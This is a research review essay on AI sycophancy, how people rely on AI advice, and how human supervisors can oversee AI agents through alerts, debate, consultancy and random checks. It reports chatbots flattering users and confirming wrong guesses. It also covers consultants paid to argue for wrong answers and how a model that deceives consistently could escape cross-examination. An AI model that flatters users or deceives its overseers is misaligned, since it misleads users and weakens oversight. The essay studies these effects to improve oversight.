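A sycophantic answer can mislead people without containing anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. You see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy. It is often sensible, but it fails when the real rule is broader than the guess. Here the rule was just "three even numbers," so every example that fitted the narrow guess also fitted the rule.

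Suppose you think your narrow guess and the broad rule are equally likely, and a chatbot that knows your guess shows you 8, 10, 12. If it always picks an example that fits your guess, you would see such an example whichever rule is true, so the probability of your guess should stay at 0.50. But you may mistakenly assume that the chatbot drew the sequence at random from all those the rule allows. With even numbers up to 20, the narrow rule allows 8 sequences and the broad rule allows 1,000, so this sequence would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule. Reasoning correctly from that assumption would raise your belief in your guess to 0.99.

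In the experiment, 557 people completed three rounds with a chatbot. In each round, they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
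| Whatever an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to agree, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the chatbot that always confirmed the guess. People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94 percent of them were wrong. People shown random numbers were five times as likely to find the rule and were far less sure of themselves. However, 16 percent of the random-number group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot always confirmed, so the exact change in confidence is less certain.

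### Agreement in real conversations

Agreeable answers also affect how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

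In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. However, the researchers had instructed these chatbots to be sycophantic, and standard models had no such effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what to predict about the stock market. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, discuss the decision with an AI model or discuss it with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

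The ordinary model was slanted, giving roughly eight arguments for the person's leaning for every five against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If people had simply absorbed the slant, their choices should have moved further apart, and 82 percent of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected that. The more sycophantic version also brought choices closer together, but by less.

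Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, as a car buyer can allow for a seller's habit of showing the best results. That fits their finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. The slanted replies also contained real information, including arguments against the person's leaning. People in the number puzzle, by contrast, got only examples and could not see which ones the chatbot had left out.

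People felt more confident after talking to the AI. Some of that confidence was justified, because the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in decisions with a correct answer. Greater confidence alone therefore does not show that people have become credulous.

People can trust the less reliable of two sources more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and another had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82 percent of the time and the ordinary one 60 percent. Yet people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary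 one.

The accuracy-first version also made people less sure of their opinions more often, in 14 percent of discussions compared with 4 percent for the ordinary version, although the average change in confidence didn't differ reliably between the two. Naveed and Fain point out that the versions differed in warmth as well as in agreement, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement.

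### The same evidence, with and without asking

The experiments on sycophancy show how agreeable answers affect people, but they don't isolate the effect of having asked for an answer. Most participants told a chatbot their views, and the researchers varied its replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, describes one experiment in which 804 people only imagined a conflict and read a reply that the researchers had prepared. Agreeable answers can evidently affect people who didn't write the question themselves.

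Leung and Urminsky came closer to holding the answer constant. They gave 251 people one of three search terms about caffeine (benefits, risks or both) and showed everyone the same results, which people took to be the results for their own term. Beliefs didn't differ reliably between the three groups. Since the query's wording alone had no detectable effect, the search results must have changed people's minds in the earlier experiment. But the groups had only about 84 people each, too few to rule out a small effect. The participants also didn't choose their own search terms, so the test shows how people read results under a given label, not whether they trust results more after writing the question themselves.

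*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether evidence counts for more when people choose it. In the second experiment, 18 people saw two patches of dots and judged which had more. They then had a few seconds to look again before giving a final answer. In one session they looked at whichever patch they liked. In the other, the experimenters controlled how long each patch appeared, and on two-thirds of trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other.

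When people could look freely, they spent longer on the patch they had already picked, and the more they did so, the less likely they were to change their minds. When the experimenters set the viewing times, extra time on the chosen patch did not affect whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that looking more at one side of the evidence entrenches a decision only if people control where they look. This is the clearest sign in this research that people weigh evidence differently when they choose it. Similarly, Chambon and colleagues found that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones only after free choices.

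A selection effect could also produce this pattern. People who are about to stick with the left-hand patch may look at it longer because they already favour it. Viewing time would then predict their decision without causing it, and the link would vanish if someone else set the times. The two sessions also showed people different sequences of views, which a yoked design would have kept the same.

Choosing what to look at did no visible harm in this task. People's accuracy, confidence and rate of changing their minds were about the same in both sessions. But both patches were always available to look at, whereas someone who asks only whether coffee is bad for the heart may never see the evidence that it isn't.

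## How should AI assistants offer answers so that people rely on them appropriately?

Designers of AI assistants must decide when people see the assistant's answers. The assistant can wait for a question, show an answer by default, or use a rule that predicts when an answer would help. If it waits, fewer people see its wrong answers, but fewer also see its right ones, and some people will never ask because they don't realise they are mistaken.

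ChatGPT originally only replied to people. In September 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, a feature that did research on its own and sent people updates based on their chats and connected apps, such as their calendar. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) justifies this by saying that asking is "limited by what you know to ask for." This is fair, since a traveller who doesn't know about a cancellation has no reason to ask about it. OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, explains that proactive help is most useful when, among other things, users can steer it, and directs people instead to scheduled tasks, which keep sending messages after a single request.

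By October 2026, several companies were competing to offer assistants that act unprompted. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) presents Claude Duet, which was not yet widely available, as a rival to Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after launch, though most people had no idea what to do with such assistants.

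### What a request button fixes and what it misses

Suppose you answer 100 questions with the help of an AI system that is right 90 percent of the time. You feel sure about 70 of them and get 63 right. You feel unsure about the other 30 and would get 15 right on your own. If the system answers only when you press a request button, you ask about only those 30 and accept every answer, so you get 27 of them right. Your total rises from 78 without help to 90.

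Of your ten remaining mistakes, three are wrong answers you accepted from the AI. You asked because you were unsure, so you would have had trouble noticing the errors. The other seven are on questions you didn't ask the AI because you felt sure of your answers. It would have answered about six of them correctly.

Showing every answer by default would give you a chance to fix those six. But the AI would also be wrong about six of the 63 questions you had confidently got right, and you might switch to its answer. Here the possible gain and loss are equal, because your confident answers are exactly as accurate as the AI's. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time, default answers could fix nearly all seven mistakes and would put only about one correct answer at risk. If it were right 70 percent of the time, they could fix about five and put 19 at risk. (All this assumes that the AI's mistakes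 are unrelated to yours.)

A request button therefore protects people from wrong AI answers to questions they can handle themselves. It doesn't help people who are confidently wrong, and the people who still see the AI's wrong answers are the ones least able to spot the mistakes.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026) found much the same pattern. They had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI model that was right 92.5 percent of the time. The AI's answer appeared beside the photographs for half of the 160 pairs. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, and they did so 27 percent of the time.

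The table compares the odds of a correct decision with the odds when the answer appeared automatically. A figure of 1 means no difference. The figures are based on estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked for the answer | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Person did not ask | 0.7 | 2.0 |

When the AI was right, people did best if they had asked for its answer, but when it was wrong, they did best if they hadn't. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same with a button for requesting answers as without one. The 0.7 for people who asked and got a wrong answer could be due to chance, because the AI made few mistakes. People also chose which pairs to ask about, and Kokje and colleagues think they asked when they couldn't decide, so the higher figure for correct answers they requested doesn't prove that asking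 made the answers more persuasive.

The effect of a request button also depends on what it offers. In another experiment with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, and people could request a score showing how similar the two faces were. They requested it for 12 percent of pairs when the AI was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. After requesting the score, they followed the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request an answer when they are undecided but request more information about it when they doubt it. But their doubts were often misplaced. When the AI was right, people who requested the score did worse than those who saw it automatically.

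### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs, which they call "cognitive forcing functions," including delaying the AI's advice and making people request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanations automatically. However, as Kokje and colleagues point out, the paper combines the results for different designs, so it is hard to tell whether the request button worked on its own. Lu, Wang and Yin add in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that cognitive forcing tends to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

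In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people first judge some pairs of faces without the AI's help. The AI's answer then appeared only if it contradicted theirs, and they could change their minds. For other pairs, the AI's answer appeared from the start. The table shows how often people's final decisions were wrong, calculated from the shares the researchers report.

| | AI's answer from the start | AI's answer only after a conflicting decision |
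|---|---|---|
| AI right, but final decision differed from it | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| AI wrong, and final decision matched it | 28% | 38% |
| Correct decisions overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but leads people to reject more correct advice. This fits only the pairs where people saw the AI's answer, and the totals for this experiment show the opposite on both counts. When the delayed answer appeared, people rejected it 41 percent of the time if it was right and accepted it 16 percent of the time if it was wrong. But it appeared only to people who had just decided against it, so it is unsurprising that they often rejected it.

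The 38 percent has a different cause. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people made the same mistake on their own. No answer appeared, and because they knew the rule for when answers appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed with them. The design gave them no reason to look again, though this isn't over-reliance in the usual sense. The two figures for wrong AI answers rest on only about 73 and 97 mistakes.

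Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the two designs, but it was higher with either one than with no AI. Asking people to decide first seems to change which mistakes they make more than how many they make.

### Letting the system decide when to speak

A system can also use a person's first answer to predict whether advice would help. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built such a system for people estimating how likely criminal defendants are to break the terms of their release before trial. Advice can make good judgements worse, which is one reason to withhold it. In data from an earlier experiment, people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's 36 percent of the time, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made 32 percent of those better estimates worse.

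Noti and Chen trained their system on 6,250 past estimates to recognise when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's. They then had 1,096 people make 50 estimates each, with advice on different schedules. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect accuracy. The last column uses a measure close to the weight of advice.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Influence of the advice |
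|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | n/a |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| When the system predicted it would help | 0.622 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.79 |

The system gave advice for 37 percent of estimates, and people did better with this selective advice than with constant advice, though the advantage was much smaller on a score that penalises large errors more heavily (0.781 compared with 0.770). With selective advice, people wrongly rated 23 percent of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 percent under constant advice, but they missed 51 percent of those who broke the terms, compared with 42 percent.

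People also followed advice far more closely when they saw it less often. Even among those who received advice at random, people who happened to see less of it gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it. If so, an assistant that rarely interrupts will have more influence each time it does, and a badly chosen interruption will do more damage. The approach also requires knowing what the person thinks before the advice appears and having past cases with known outcomes, and a chat assistant often has neither.

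People can set the rule for when the AI offers help, as they did with the timer in the Rush Hour puzzles. Luo and colleagues found that people rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 with the timer and 4.1 with the button, but the difference was reliable only after allowing for how much help people had used or how far they had got. People got no further through the puzzles with either mode than with no AI. Some people with the button wished the AI would step in when they were stuck, while one person with the timer would have preferred a button. The evidence for the timer therefore mostly concerns comfort rather than over-reliance.

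An assistant can also interrupt without giving an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players. At critical moments, the AI either showed them the best move or only alerted them that the moment was critical. Seeing the best move helped more with the immediate move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. The alert improved both the immediate move and later ones. The alert alone gave expert players more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move, but it gave weaker players less. Because the AI's advice was extremely accurate, the experiment shows a drawback of relying on good advice but doesn't test how well people handle bad advice.

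### Making people check the answer

Designers can also try to make people examine advice more carefully without changing when it appears. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) required students to write down why they accepted or rejected each AI suggestion. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the AI's explanations according to how much people trusted it. In their last experiment, Lu and colleagues let people ask to see how another person had judged the same case.

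| Remedy | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | 65% → 41% | 19% → 14% |
| Explanations that depend on trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 56% → 42% when trust was high | 65% → 44% when trust was low |
| Second opinion on request (Lu and colleagues, 31 people who used it) | 61% → 47% | No reliable change |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which makes rejection look more common.

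Asking people to write down their reasons has the clearest support, because it made students better at telling good suggestions from bad. In a university class, 129 students wrote a proposal for analysing data and then received eight suggestions from an AI model, four of them deliberately flawed. One, for example, recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and cited fictitious references. Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of every type. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

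However, their reasons were often weak. One student accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice." Having to write something may have helped mainly by slowing students down. The experiment can't rule this out because no group simply had to wait. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the typical time spent on the decisions rose from about two minutes to about five. The extra time may be worthwhile when half the suggestions are bad, as in this class, but people probably wouldn't tolerate it for every reply from an assistant that is usually right.

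Srinivasan and Thomason tried to limit extra checking to moments when people needed it. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust strongly predicted whether they accepted the AI's next answer. Doctors diagnosing patients accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

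The AI gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The figures in the table come from a test in which 30 people in each group answered science questions with a real language model. Giving reasons for doubt every time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw these reasons than if they never saw them. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't reduce under-reliance.

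The main obstacle is that an ordinary assistant doesn't know how much someone trusts it. The researchers' estimates, based on how past questions had gone, were only moderately accurate. People also seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right. And high trust can be deserved. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, adding warnings whenever people trust it would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

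The result for second opinions is the weakest of the three. Lu and colleagues had 336 people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the AI's judgement, and some people could also request another participant's. People who had this option, whether or not they used it, rejected more correct AI advice. They also accepted less wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The more encouraging figures in the table cover only 31 people who requested at least one opinion, in a version of the experiment where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

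Those 31 people chose to ask for second opinions, so they may already have been more sceptical of the AI than the people Lu and colleagues compared them with, who were similar in age, education and so on but had no such option. When second opinions disagreed with the AI more often, the people who requested them accepted less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. People were also not very good at knowing when to ask. Those who used the option in the first version asked about 51 percent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right.

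### Correcting a slanted question

Checking an answer carefully doesn't help much if the question already excluded half the evidence. An assistant could reword the question neutrally, answer the opposite question as well, or point out what the person didn't ask.

Neutral rewording would turn "is coffee bad for the heart" into "how does coffee affect the heart" before the assistant replies. Dubois and colleagues tested a similar step, but only on AI models. Leung and Urminsky tested broader searches and answers on people. Neither set of experiments shows that people ended up with more accurate beliefs.

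Answering the opposite question has better support. In Leung and Urminsky's research, just imagining the results of the opposite search reduced the influence of one-sided searches. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a similar approach, giving people reasons for doubt, and it led those with high trust to make more correct decisions. But their participants chose between fixed answers and hadn't written a slanted question.

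The assistant could instead add a note such as "You asked about risks, so this answer leaves out possible benefits." That might help people who don't notice omissions, but it wouldn't give them the missing information. Leung and Urminsky's balanced answers and Srinivasan and Thomason's reasons for doubt did, so their results don't establish whether a note alone would be enough.

If the assistant rewords a question without showing the change, the person may not notice that it answered a different question. Someone who asked about the risks of coffee because a doctor had told them to avoid caffeine, for example, may want to read only about the risks. Showing the reworded question above the reply would let them change it back.

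## Should people who oversee AI ask for information or have it sent to them?

An assistant can reword a slanted question, but only if someone thinks to ask it. This matters most for people whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to decide which customers get refunds. A human supervisor would monitor the agent through an oversight interface, meaning the screens, alerts and query tools for checking and correcting it.

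The interface could wait for the supervisor to ask questions, such as "Did anyone get paid twice this week?" That would find double payments, but the supervisor would miss refunds to fake accounts if they never thought to ask about them. The supervisor might also believe the replies too readily. Alternatively, the interface could send an alert whenever a refund looked suspicious. The supervisor would hear about unexpected problems, but would learn to dismiss the alerts if most were false alarms.

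### Alerts and look-up links in medicine

Medicine is the best-studied case. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software can check the patient's record and show an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Other software gives advice only when a doctor looks for it. For example, a doctor can click a look-up link, often called an infobutton, to open reference material about the drug or diagnosis on the screen.

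Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials of software that advises doctors. The software improved medical practice in nearly 70 percent of them. Software that gave advice automatically was more likely to improve practice, even after the reviewers accounted for its other features.

The success of automatic advice in the review counts against overseeing anything by questions alone, since a doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact has no reason to click a look-up link. The review doesn't show that doctors believed automatic advice more, because more of them may have seen it. It also compared different systems in different trials, so something else about the automatic systems could explain part of their success. All the trials date from 2003 or earlier.

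However, people can stop paying attention to automatic alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors sometimes override more than 90 percent of medication alerts, and repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, causing doctors to miss important alerts.

Doctors who override most alerts still seem to pay at least some attention to them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department where doctors overrode 64 percent of 102,887 alerts. The rate was lower for the most severely ill patients (57 percent) than for the least ill (69 percent), and lower among senior doctors (56 percent) than among trainees (64 percent). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for other factors.

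A high override rate isn't necessarily bad either, because people should override false alarms. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked medical records for 382 alerts about 20 drugs and judged only 28 (7 percent) clinically relevant. They picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often. Still, counting overrides can't show whether doctors were careless unless someone checks which alerts were right, just as counting accepted advice can't show whether people rely on it too much.

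### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means assuming all is well when the alarm is silent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed problems give them a reason to rely less.

A designer usually has to trade missed errors off against false alarms. In an invented example, a shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. A sensitive alarm flags 90 of the wrong refunds and 5 percent of the correct ones, while a strict alarm flags 60 of the wrong refunds and 0.5 percent of the correct ones.

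| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 585 | 110 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 55% |
| Wrong refunds without an alert | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that a refund without an alert is wrong | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The sensitive alarm catches more wrong refunds than the strict one only if the supervisor investigates over two-thirds of its alerts. A supervisor who gets tired of false alarms and investigates only half of the sensitive alarm's alerts, picked more or less at random, will catch 45 wrong refunds. Investigating all of the strict alarm's alerts would catch 60.

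In Noti and Chen's experiment, people followed advice more closely when they saw it less often, which suggests that a strict alarm would get more attention. But the 40 wrong refunds would go through without an alarm, and a supervisor who assumes that no alarm means no error won't ask about them.

### Questioning one expert or judging two

Supervisors can also question the AI directly. Researchers test this with a set-up called consultancy, in which a judge questions a single consultant who argues for one answer. They often compare it with debate, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge decides who is right.

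Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges difficult questions, each with two possible answers, about science fiction stories the judges hadn't read. The consultants and debaters were either people, many from a university debating team, or GPT-4. They could read the story and quote short passages, which the interface marked as genuine. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. After each round, judges said how likely each answer was and chose whether to continue.

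| | Sessions | Judge was correct | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, so an error of 0.17 means their confidence was off by about 17 percentage points. With human experts, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. With GPT-4, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

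Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of all mistakes in human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants supplied more new quoted text per round than the two debaters together, but they had a stake in the answer and chose what to quote, and nobody else was there to point out what was missing.

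GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one. This result gives little reassurance about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

When judges were less than 90 percent sure, they tended to be overconfident after questioning a human consultant and underconfident after a human debate. At higher confidence, they were overconfident in every setting. Judges could also question the debaters, so the comparison shows the value of having an opponent and is not evidence that people believe answers too readily when they ask the questions.

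### Does the judge's own questioning help?

Two comparisons from earlier work by Akbir Khan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of asking. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan's team found no improvement from letting the judge ask questions during a debate, whether the judge was a person or an AI model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that Khan's team also found little difference between consultancies in which the judge asked questions and ones in which the judge just read the consultant's case. So the judge's questions seem to have added little to accuracy.

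Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models in place of human judges. They found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, from reading to mathematics, when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Cutting the rounds from three to one made no significant difference in either set-up, which again suggests that extra questioning helped little.

A consultant that is wrong half of the time is unusually bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing a consultant to defend answers it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. Because of this problem, Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was correct for 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing when it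 was right and when it was wrong.

Judges were much better at spotting a wrong answer when a second model argued against it in a debate, though slightly worse at recognising a right one. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, judges who read a debate did little or no better than judges who answered the question without help.

Newer experiments suggest that people benefit from debate too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people's beliefs about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single consultant, accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 percent. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower,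 and 58 percent is only slightly better than chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy on claims about COVID-19, for both human and AI judges.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Most supervisors will deal with an AI that is usually right and isn't trying to mislead them. Recchia and colleagues tested this situation with 192 people, who each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and answered again. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and they had tips for cross-examining it.

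Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the answers the AI gave when asked directly. Those direct answers were wrong on one question per participant, and people got only 72 of those 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had changed its answer and argued for the correct one during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

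Skilled questioning can expose mistakes, but it failed nearly two-thirds of the time here. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that makes consistent errors or deceives competently.

Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they asked questions. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, although their overall accuracy wasn't reliably higher. In this simple form of debate, the supervisor doesn't have to think of the counterargument.

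In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Looking things up made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They ended up about as accurate as the AI, which was right 75 percent of the time. Some also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate, but it didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40 percent of those questions would be useful.

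The growing confidence resembles what Aslett and colleagues found when people looked up false news stories. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, since people who already had the AI's answer may have counted support for any part of it as support for the whole. The experiment cannot show whether doing the research themselves made people more credulous, because nobody in it read the same evidence without having searched for it.

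### Who called in the AI?

An AI system can also check a human's work, either because the person asks it to or automatically. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested whether this affects the trust of someone watching. In a simulated advising session, 157 people played students planning their courses. In some versions, the human advisor failed to notice that a student had picked an invalid course. An AI assistant then caught the mistake, either after the advisor asked it to check or because it was monitoring the session automatically. (The paper calls the help that the advisor asked for "proactive" and the automatic help "reactive", which reverses the more common use of those words.)

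Students trusted the advisor less after a mistake, even though they always ended up with a valid schedule. They didn't trust the AI any more for catching the mistake. Whether the advisor had asked for the check made no reliable difference to trust in the advisor, the AI or the two as a team. A separate statistical analysis favoured "no difference" by a factor of 3.7 to 6.7, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

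The result is useful to an organisation worried that automatic corrections will embarrass its staff in front of clients. It is only indirect evidence about requested answers, because the students rated a request someone else had made. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so the study did not test whether people would trust a wrong correction too much.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring and biometric identification. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

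Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. This applies especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The article doesn't specify whether overseers should ask for information or receive it automatically.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

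Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but they still accepted most of its mistakes in the first experiment and became more confident in them in the second. A related criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act* is that the law focuses on providers and so does too little about the design and context that cause the bias. One provision of Article 14 goes beyond awareness by requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

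### An interface for the refund supervisor

The shop could combine alerts and free questions with fixed checks that the supervisor carries out every day, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the interface picks 200 refunds at random from those that the strict alarm didn't flag, there is about a 56 percent chance that the sample will include at least one of the 40 wrong refunds. Even a sample with no errors would help the supervisor put an upper limit on how many mistakes the alarm is likely to be missing.

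Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain why such checks deserve more weight than an AI's answers. In their example, a conference organiser has to decide whether a schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule will fail at least one time in 20, however persuasively the AI defends it. Checking five different requirements at random would expose a single fault a quarter of the time. A request for clarification has no guaranteed chance of exposing a fault, so Zhang and colleagues don't count clarifying questions as evidence, although the replies can help the organiser decide what to check next.

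More checks aren't always better, because people make mistakes when they check. If an organiser runs 20 checks on a schedule, gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and rejects the schedule if any check fails, a perfect schedule could have as little as a 36 percent chance of passing (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Zhang and colleagues recommend taking the person's effort, expertise and fatigue into account when setting the number of checks. Their argument is mathematical, and they haven't tested it on people.

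For the shop, the whole interface might look like this:

| Part of the interface | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | The supervisor judges a random sample of unflagged refunds from the original records, before seeing the agent's reasons. | Zhang and colleagues supply the mathematics for random checks, but no test with people. |
| Alerts | A strict alarm flags the most suspicious refunds automatically. | Kawamoto and colleagues found that automatic advice worked better in medicine. Nobody in those trials was supervising an AI agent. |
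| Reasons and feedback | The supervisor writes a short reason for dismissing an alert, and gets a monthly report on which dismissals were mistakes. | Trials in Kawamoto and colleagues' review directly support both features, again in medicine. |
| Free questions | The supervisor can ask the agent anything about any refund. | In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who questioned an AI freely did worse than the AI alone. |
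| An opposing case | When the agent defends a refund, a second model argues against it. | Michael and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues, found that debate helped human judges, though not when GPT-4 was the debater. |

The fixed checks should come first, because people who have already seen an AI's answer may look for evidence that supports it. This is an inference from Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, and no study in the table tested the parts together.

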